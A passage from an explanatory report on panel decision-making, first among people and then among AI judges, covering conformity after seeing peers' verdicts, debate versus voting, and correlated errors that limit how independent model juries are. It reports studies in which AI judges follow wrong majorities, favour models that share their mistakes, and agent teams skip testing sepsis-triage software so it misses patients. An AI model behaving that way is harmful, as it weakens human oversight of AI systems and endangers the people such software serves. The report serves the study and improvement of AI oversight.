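A chair can also learn from first judgments whether members disagree, and disagreement seems to make discussion more useful. Stasser and Titus expected this effect but found no evidence of it. In their experiment, the facts they handed out created only a loose split in opinion. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested the idea more directly. Students read some of the facts about four applicants for an airline pilot job, and each privately noted a preference. The researchers then formed groups of three with chosen mixes of preferences.

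| Members' preferences before talking | Groups that chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best applicant | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best applicant | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups whose members agreed. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different applicants.

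The gain from disagreement when nobody was right is barely significant (*P* = 0.044). The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, because they had to work with the preferences the students happened to have.

In the experiment's 116 groups with scattered facts, the best applicant never had a majority before the discussion, so a majority vote on first preferences would never have chosen them. After the discussion, 40 of the groups chose the best applicant. The researchers formed the groups to guarantee that voting would fail, so the result doesn't show how often discussion ordinarily beats voting. But it does show that a group can overcome a wrong majority when its members exchange reasons. Becker's groups, which saw only each other's votes, usually moved further toward whichever answer the majority had favored.

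If members have different information, a unanimous first vote may be a reason to discuss the case longer. Seven reviewers who all favor approval on their sealed slips might all be wrong, like the student groups that agreed on the same weaker applicant. The chair could ask each of them for a fact that the others may not know, or assign someone to argue for rejection. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews of research in which assigned critics improved groups' decisions.

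### Arguments that members can check

Discussion is especially useful when a member who has the right answer can prove it to the others. The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task is a well-known example. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could.

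In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9 percent of students working alone solved the task, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. A majority vote among students working alone would almost always be wrong, but in a discussion, one person who explains why the 7 matters can convince everyone else. According to research cited in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), a group can sometimes find an answer that none of its members had beforehand.

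Few panels get questions with such clear answers. Nobody can prove that a given number of missed strokes is tolerable, although members can check whether the trial report counted the strokes correctly. Even a provable answer may not help if members start by announcing their preferences. In another experiment, Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and their co-authors found that people were less biased toward facts that supported their first choice when the question had a provable answer, but only if they didn't know what the others preferred.

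### Forecasting teams

Forecasters can check each other's evidence, even though nobody can prove a forecast in advance. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how their research group, the Good Judgment Project, tested this in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over two years, volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

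In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts. Others joined online teams of up to 25, whose members could share news and criticize each other's reasoning. The volunteers who saw the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than those who worked entirely alone, and team members were more accurate than both.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. In the second year, volunteers with no training in probability averaged 0.16 in teams and 0.26 working alone on forecasts made in the last week of a question. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would get these scores by giving the correct outcome a probability of about 72 percent and 64 percent, respectively.

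Discussion may not explain the whole difference, because the teams also received training in how to work together. The scores also measure individual forecasters, not their pooled forecasts. Teammates who read the same news probably make similar mistakes, so averaging their forecasts may help less than averaging the forecasts of people who worked alone. The results are good evidence that discussion makes people better forecasters, but weaker evidence that it beats pooling their private forecasts.

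### Several small debates

Navajas and colleagues directly compared discussion with pooling, using the audience at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. The 5,180 participants first answered eight questions privately, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions privately again.

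The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first private answers. However, a single group's answer was no better than the average of its members' first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of their ten members' first answers.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose private answers to a question are 10 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20, while discussion halves the bias to 5 and the groups' answers have a standard deviation of 12. The expected squared error of an average is the squared bias, plus the variance divided by the number of answers.

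| Answers averaged | From bias | From scatter | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 private answers | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 1 group's answer | 25 | 144 | 169 |
| 1,400 private answers | 100 | 0.3 | 100.3 |
| 4 groups' answers | 25 | 36 | 61 |

Averaging more private answers removes their random scatter but leaves the bias they share. Discussion reduces that bias, but each group may drift in its own direction, so discussion in a single group helps little. Averaging the answers of several groups removes much of the drift. In the real experiment, the groups' answers were also less biased than the average of their members' first answers. Answers within each group moved closer together, while the groups moved further apart.

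The average of the second private answers was generally more accurate than the groups' agreed answers. It was most accurate when each answer came from a different group, and the average of five such answers beat the average of everyone's first answers. Having a second try can't explain this improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3 percent on the questions nobody had discussed.

Navajas and colleagues then asked 100 students in a laboratory how their groups had reached agreement. The students gave the highest rating to sharing arguments and reasoning together, and a much lower one to averaging their estimates. This may be why these groups improved so much more than the Zurich students, who saw each other's numbers but not the reasons for them.

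The audience answered general-knowledge questions, with no boss in the group and little reason to defend an answer. Only 280 of about 950 groups had complete data, and those groups may have been more careful than the rest. Still, a hospital with fifteen reviewers could try splitting them into three groups that discuss a system separately. If a forceful first speaker misleads one group, the other two can outvote it, but only if the groups stay apart until each has recorded its answer.

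### Sharing facts before verdicts

A panel can sometimes get much of the benefit of discussion without meeting. In the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, most people who read all the facts before forming an opinion chose correctly without speaking to anyone. A chair could therefore ask members for their facts in writing, circulate them, and only then collect private verdicts. The chair could also arrange the facts by option. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that people who listed and structured all the information were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option.

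If members must meet to share their facts, they could do so before writing down a first verdict, then discuss their reasons and vote again privately. The first verdict would be less independent than one written before the meeting, but it would draw on much more of what the panel knows, and members wouldn't have committed to a view after seeing only some of the facts.

Written facts are not always enough, because members may not realize which of their facts the others need. In the earlier example of a panel setting requirements, nobody else saw why an override mattered until the nurse explained it. Discussion helps most when knowledge is spread among members like this, when they can test each other's arguments, and when the panel is large enough to hold several separate debates. If everyone has read the same file and the answer depends on a judgment that nobody can prove, the panel probably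 loses little by voting privately without discussion.

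## Do AI judges conform when they see each other's verdicts?

The models on an AI panel usually all get the same file, so none of them has a fact that the others lack. Among people, discussion helps least under these conditions. Developers still often let the models read each other's verdicts and reasons before a final vote, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. In experiments, this makes the models agree much more but seldom makes the majority verdict more accurate.

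### How a panel of AI judges works

An LLM judge is a large language model that gives a verdict on a piece of work, often another model's. A developer writes a prompt containing the task, the work and instructions for judging it, and the model replies with a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect", usually with reasons. Developers use these judges to compare AI systems, to provide feedback for training new models and to pick the best of several answers (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*). LLM judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Feng and colleagues estimate that the 19,500 comparisons in their test cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model and would cost about $82,000 with human experts.

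LLM judges can be unreliable even when they judge alone. Feng and colleagues asked 13 models which of two answers was better, then asked again with the order reversed. When the answers were of similar quality, even the most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave incompatible verdicts on 25 percent of pairs.

In a multi-round panel of AI judges, each judge first decides after seeing only the case. In the next round, its prompt also includes the other judges' verdicts and some of their reasons, and it decides again. The panel may repeat this several times before taking a majority vote. The judges learn about each other only through their prompts, so researchers can remove the reasons or make up verdicts while keeping everything else the same, which is much harder to do with people.

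### Seven judges and 600 programs

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Yang Shu of Zhejiang University asked seven judges from seven companies whether 600 short programs were correct. Shu ran each program against a full set of tests to check the verdicts. After a blind round, the judges went through three more rounds in which each judge saw the other six verdicts without names, along with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. The table covers the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

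| | Blind round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Programs with a 4 to 3 split | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual verdicts that changed | | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Majority correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The first exchange produced nearly all of the new agreement, but the majority verdict was right on only two more programs. Excluding ties, on a slightly larger set of 323 programs, judges who changed their verdicts in that exchange moved toward the majority of their peers 96.3 percent of the time.

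Most of these changes probably made the individual judge more accurate. In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, unanimously on eight of them. On each of the other 16, at most three judges were right, so conforming to a wrong majority could have changed at most 48 verdicts from right to wrong. The judges changed about 240 verdicts in the first exchange and seldom moved against a majority, so most of the changes must have been from wrong to right. As in the Zurich experiment, the members improved while the group's answer stayed about the same.

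The panel also stopped disagreeing, which removed a signal that could have warned an outsider of errors. After the third round, it was wrong on 22 programs, all by unanimous verdict. In the blind round, two-thirds of its wrong decisions had been split votes, but so had most of its correct ones. A split vote was therefore only a weak warning, since the panel was wrong on 9 percent of split votes and 7 percent of unanimous ones. A close vote was a better warning. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right 65 percent of the time when it won by 4 to 3, and 86 percent of the time otherwise.

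Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel. He replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of a partial check, which ran each program on a fifth of its tests. In the blind round, this corrected the panel's decision on two programs. After the judges had seen each other's verdicts, it never changed a decision, because a single vote can only change a 4 to 3 result and almost no 4 to 3 results were left.

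### How much of the agreement is conformity?

To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated the first exchange with different information in the prompt. The table compares the results for 280 programs.

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| Blind round, for comparison | 43% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| No verdicts, only a request to take a careful second look | 84% |
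| The other judges' real verdicts | 90% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

Asking the judges to look again without showing them each other's verdicts produced 79.6 percent of the rise in agreement, so conformity can't explain that part. Each judge may have made a few careless mistakes and corrected them on the second look.

This also makes the 96.3 percent figure less striking. The majority is usually right, so a judge that corrects its own mistake will usually move toward the majority even if it isn't following anyone. Seeing real verdicts without reasons raised unanimity by 6 percentage points more than a second look did, which is better evidence of conformity. Adding the reasons raised it by another 4.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). These differences may understate conformity, since a judge that would have changed its verdict on its own might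 instead copy its peers' verdicts when it can see them.

When judges who saw random verdicts changed their own, they moved toward the displayed majority 89.5 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that they would follow any majority, because the random verdicts were "correct" 82 percent of the time, to match the real ones. With six such verdicts, about 99 percent of majorities are for "correct". The judges therefore mostly switched from "incorrect" to "correct", which they might also have done on a second look without seeing other verdicts.

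A panel that wants to preserve its original disagreement should save the blind verdicts before asking the judges to reconsider, even privately.

The experiment's main weakness is that it lost many of the hardest cases. Shu had to drop more than half of the programs because at least one judge's reply contained no readable verdict. The blind panel had split 4 to 3 on 31 percent of the programs lost in the first exchange, compared with 4 percent of those that remained. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in most of these losses. With that judge excluded, unanimity rose similarly, from 55 to 95 percent, but that analysis still covered only 298 programs.

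The judges were also mostly small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku. On the same programs, one judge changed 0.7 percent of its verdicts after seeing its peers' verdicts, and another changed 26 percent. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 74 to 97 percent, and unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

### Do stronger models resist a majority?

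Recent models still follow others, at least when several answers are reasonable. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. To measure which words each model favored and how strongly, they asked it 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence, for example with a word to describe the destruction of a rainforest. The model then chose from four words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten invented participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

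If the participants picked a word that the model had sometimes used itself, the model chose it 22 percentage points more often after seeing one participant's choice, and 49 points more often after seeing ten. If the model had never used the word but it was close in meaning to the model's usual choice, the increase with ten participants was 30 points. If the meaning was very different, there was no increase. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

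Following others did no harm here, because more than one word could fit the sentence. But the results suggest that an AI judge is most likely to adopt its peers' verdict when it is already undecided between two, and those are the cases where an organization most needs a panel. A judge that is sure a program is broken may keep its verdict however many peers disagree, but that helps little if the whole panel would have found the fault anyway.

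In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions with a single correct answer and showed them the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step cut this to 6.7 percent. One small model switched 41 percent of the time, but none of the others switched more than 17 percent of the time.

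The models also responded to group labels that had nothing to do with the question. They followed the wrong majority 16.7 percent of the time when the prompt put them in the same group as their peers, and 7.6 percent of the time when it put them in a different group. Even meaningless names such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect.

A single ally with the right answer didn't help the models as it had helped Asch's students. When the majority came from the model's own group, adding a peer from that group who gave the right answer made almost no difference. When that peer came from the other group, the models followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4 percent of the time. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these group effects. A panel can also avoid these effects by hiding from judges which company's model gave each verdict.

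A moderator can add to the pressure to conform. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), pairs of models debated controversial topics under instructions to be contrarian. Their final positions were more alike when the moderator, also a model, was instructed to build consensus than when it was instructed to be neutral.

### Does exchange make the verdicts more accurate?

Groups of models that debate often do better than one model, but a group can also gain from voting without debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effects of debating and voting. It tested five copies of the same small model on seven sets of questions, using several forms of debate with two, three or five rounds.

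| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72% | 62% |
| Five copies, best form of debate | 74% | 70% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

Voting alone explains the improvement, and in some cases debate erased most of it. On arithmetic, a vote among five copies of Qwen was right 99 percent of the time, but only 76 percent of the time when the copies first read each other's answers for two rounds.

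Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each judge treats the answers it reads as additional evidence. Suppose a judge starts with six units of evidence for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. It then reads five answers from judges like itself, of which three are right on average. Counting each answer as one unit gives nine units out of fifteen for the right answer, still 60 percent. If four of the five happen to be right, the judge's chance of being right rises to 67 percent, and if only two are, it falls to 53 percent. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its current one, a martingale. Debate can therefore push a panel either way, but on average it doesn't bring the judges closer to the truth.

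This theoretical model leaves out the reasons behind answers, so it treats good and bad arguments as equally persuasive. As it predicts, the average accuracy of individual AI models stayed roughly flat from round to round in the experiments. Shu's judges seem to have improved individually, but judging a second time can explain much of that improvement.

More capable models may argue better, but it is hard to tell from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) whether that helps. Ji had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One was told to be skeptical, one to defend the claim, and one to check it as an expert in the field. On six sets of claims, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it, but the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. On the set where the panel had gained 8.5 points,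 it did 1.3 points worse than a stronger single judge.

In Ji's panel, arguments in the second round mostly repeated points from the first. The judge who spoke first tended to pull the panel toward the verdict its role favored, and changing the speaking order changed accuracy by 1.6 to 8 points, depending on the set of claims. Hiding the judges' identities changed accuracy by at most two points.

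Feng and colleagues compared debates with panels whose members voted without communicating. Their test checks whether a judge gives the same verdict when the answers swap places, not whether the verdict is correct. Panels of three different models gave slightly fewer inconsistent verdicts than their best member. Debates among copies of a small Qwen model raised the share of inconsistent verdicts from 13 to 33 percent on easy comparisons and from 39 to 65 percent on hard ones. Debates among copies of a larger Qwen model also raised the share on easy comparisons, but lowered it from 65 to 52 percent on hard ones. The panels combined different models while the debates used copies of one, so the panels' better results may not be due to the lack of communication.

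### When everyone reads about the same suspect

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which sharing reports badly misled a panel. The researchers asked teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) to work out which part of their own system had caused a failure. In one test, they planted a fault in one of twelve agents running a simulated trading firm. Each agent wrote a private report on what had gone wrong, and then all twelve voted privately.

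| Share of faults the vote identified | After writing own report | After reading all reports | After also questioning each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 50% |

The firm's data contained a harmless oddity, financial results from after the simulated date, and most of the reports mentioned it. Agents who voted on their own usually still named the real culprit. After reading that many colleagues suspected the analyst who used those data, they often added that analyst to their votes. Many votes still included the real culprit, but the analyst now had as much support.

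The reports named suspects as well as giving facts, and the summary that agents received listed every part of the system that more than one report had flagged, so the agents were also reading each other's opinions. Although the result seems to contradict the advice that panel members should share facts before they vote, the experiment can't show whether the facts or the opinions caused the harm. On two other tasks, reading the reports also made the agents more unanimous but did not significantly change their accuracy.

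Sharing only facts may not be enough for AI models either. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of language models consistently failed at hidden profiles. It also provides a set of 65 such problems, including five adapted from experiments with people, so that developers can measure this weakness.

### Where exchange helped

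Some exchanges did improve the models' answers. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the copies got 84.2 percent of medical questions right in the best debates, compared with 82.4 percent in a vote without debate. But on mathematics problems, copies with a similar mix of roles got 89 percent right in debate, compared with 94 percent in a simple vote.

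In one of Ji's tests, the panel was right 83.6 percent of the time when its members could read everything from the previous round, and 78.8 percent when they couldn't. This comparison used the same model throughout, so it is better evidence that exchange helps than the comparison with GPT-5 mini, though it covers only one set of claims. Questioning each other also helped two of the three models in the trading firm recover from the shared reports, but they never did as well as when they voted independently. Discussion also helped the AI models estimate the number of disks in a jar.

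Debate could help much more if judges who were right never changed their answers. Choi and colleagues simulated this by locking in a model's answer as soon as it was correct, and Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 percent. A real panel can't do this because no one knows in advance which answers are correct. When the researchers instead let models keep any answer that matched the majority, debates improved but on average still did no better than a simple vote.

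### Teams in which nobody checks

AI agents can also fail as a group because each leaves the judging to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both.

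With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. The gap didn't grow with capability on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

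Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix the problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams did, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had done these three things. This analysis can't prove that the missing checks caused the gap, and they explained much less of the gap on the news recommender.

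Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements at the start and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently. But the problem could affect any panel that divides up a case. If each judge examines only its own part, even independent verdicts can miss a danger that appears only when the parts work together.

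## Are AI judges independent if they never see each other's verdicts?

AI judges can't copy verdicts they never see, but they may still make the same mistakes. Developers train most large language models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so a sentence or a bug that misleads one model will often mislead others. When researchers measured how often separate judges were wrong on the same cases, panels of nine and 32 models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

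### The case for juries of models

The idea of replacing a single AI judge with a jury comes largely from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, developers usually used GPT-4 as the judge, which was expensive and tended to favor its own answers. The researchers had three smaller models from different companies decide separately whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The jury's majority verdicts agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4's did on all three sets of questions, and the jury cost less than a seventh as much.

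However, GPT-4 was worse at this task than nearly all of the jury's members, and the jury was hardly more accurate than its best member. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement, the jury scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 on the three sets, while the best member on each set scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873. The jury did reduce favoritism, because its members came from different companies and didn't all prefer the same model's answers.

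Later studies therefore compare juries with their best member. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, and gave them the reference answers. It then formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.06 points, even over 64,824 judgments, and this jury was the best of ten. In every configuration tested, judges who debated were less accurate than their strongest member judging alone.

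### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes is how many truly independent votes would carry as much information as a panel's correlated ones. Survey statisticians calculate it with the formula

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors.

The formula follows from scoring each judge 1 on a case if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and assuming that every judge's score has the same variance *v*. The sum of the scores has variance *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv*, because each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs of judges adds a covariance of *rv*. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the share of judges who are wrong, which is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For *n* independent judges, it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

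In the earlier example of seven hospital reviewers whose file was misleading in one case out of five, the correlation between two reviewers' errors was about 0.34. Their seven sealed votes were equivalent to 7/(1 + 6 × 0.34), or about 2.3, independent votes. Their majority was right 79 percent of the time, about as often as a majority of three independent reviewers would be.

### Nine models and a hundred people

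In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

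The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items.

| Task | Effective votes, nine AI judges | Effective votes, ten human labels | AI panel's accuracy | Best AI judge's accuracy |
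|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (main test) | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (another set) | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible? | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two AI answers is better? | 1.99 | not measured | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel beat its best member only in the main test, and only by 0.2 points. An organization would need cases with known answers to identify the best judge, but it would also need them to check a panel.

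If nine judges with the same error rates had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time in the main test, and all nine would almost never have been wrong at once. The actual judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for verdicts with any disagreement. An organization that accepted every unanimous verdict would still be wrong on about one in eleven of them.

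More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. A method that infers each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others lowered accuracy to 70.7 percent, probably because judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other and so appear reliable. Adjusting the weights for overlapping errors raised accuracy to 72.4 percent in the main test but lowered it from 88.7 to 86.2 percent on the explanations task. Removing a judge sometimes worked better than reweighting. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

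People seem much more independent than the models, but the comparison is biased in people's favor. Kohli simulated each human panel by randomly drawing ten of each item's hundred human labels. The most common human label also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made was scored as correct, even when the models made it too.

### Do these results carry over to other tasks?

Kohli's judges had to decide whether one sentence implies another, which a panel of overseers seldom has to do. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous. If 51 people choose one label and 49 choose another, a judge who agrees with the 49 is wrong only in a technical sense, and several judges who do so will appear to share an error.

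Ambiguity explains little of the result, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. The lowest number in the table came from comparing AI answers, a task that has a fixed answer key and is much closer to what AI judges do in practice. A similar problem appeared when Shu's seven judges assessed computer code without seeing each other's verdicts: 7 percent of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

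Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same three language datasets and found that the panel provided 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32, which decided whether online comments were toxic, provided 1.68 effective votes.

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of judges err, so it can be the same for panels with very different error rates. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 30 percent of cases and no two judges' errors are correlated. The formula gives three effective votes, but all three judges could be wrong together on 9 percent of cases or on none. If they are never all wrong together, the majority is wrong on 27 percent of cases, always with one judge dissenting. If they are all wrong on 9 percent, the majority is wrong only on those cases, but no dissenting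 vote signals a possible error.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model on a panel gets the same problem wrong. All 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have solved those problems. This failure rate of 5.2 percent was more than twice the rate predicted from the models' pairwise correlations.

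Whether models all fail together also depends on the question's format. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. The models never all missed the same question in multiple-choice form, but they all failed on ten when they had to write their own answers. A panel of AI judges graded the written answers, so grading mistakes may account for some of these failures. Like a model answering a multiple-choice question, a judge can reach a correct "approve" or "reject" by luck or for a bad reason. A panel's verdicts may therefore look more independent than its members' ability to find a system's flaws.

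### Do better models make more varied mistakes?

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that AI judges aren't independent even if they never see each other's verdicts. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. The same patterns appeared among 349 models on another set of questions.

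Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to both people and models. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the trend among accurate models, since models that all give the true answer seem to share an error when the key is wrong. The figures therefore can't measure how much of the overlap comes from similar training.

Whatever its cause, the overlap in models' errors leads a judge to accept mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the others' answers against their own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

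In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias when models graded free-form answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although on multiple-choice versions of such questions the Llama model scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models from different developers also made more similar mistakes, a trend that Goel and colleagues warn could undermine juries. A judge's independence from the model it judges matters as much as its independence from other judges, since a whole panel may approve an error that all its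 members would have made.

### What could make judges more independent?

Choosing models from different companies is the easiest remedy, but it has done little so far. In Kohli's main test, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors consisted of models from two different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

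Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not help much. If two judges each accept a share *p* of false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors on such claims, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p² + r × p(1 − p)*

If two judges each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2 percent, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each judge's error rate to 15 percent lowers it to 6.8 percent. In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from about 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly under another way of reading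 the models' judgments.

Rewording the instructions doesn't seem to work either. In Kohli's main test, new wording and a different order of labels left the effective number almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving judges personas such as "strict" or "lenient", as Laddha and colleagues did, hardly changed the accuracy of the best ones on quick verdicts.

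Panels may do better when judges are chosen for making different errors as well as for being accurate. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models, then replaced one or two of the top six with models ranked 15th or lower. The new panels had more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. But the researchers used the same items to search for the panels and to score them, so the gain may be smaller on new items.

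Judges could also work from different evidence. Gorbett and colleagues tested one version of this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to infer whether it treats a claim as true. Both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for pairs of ordinary text answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. Combining a probe with a text judge might still help, as might giving one judge a system's test results and another its incident reports.

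Asking judges about both a claim and its opposite can expose shared errors, even if it doesn't prevent them. Gorbett and colleagues asked models, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If two judges accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and this can be detected without an answer key. On three of the datasets, the check showed that at least 2 to 11 percent of the claims accepted by both models in a pair were false. The true share was 8 to 37 percent. The check misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, and few questions about a system's safety have such a clear opposite.

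Executable checks, such as running a program on test cases, seem more promising because they fail for different reasons than a judge reading the code does. Code that looks correct may fool every judge on a panel and still crash when someone runs it. In Shu's experiment, even a partial set of tests corrected the sealed panel's decision on two programs. But if a model misunderstands what a program should do, the tests it writes may contain the same misunderstanding.

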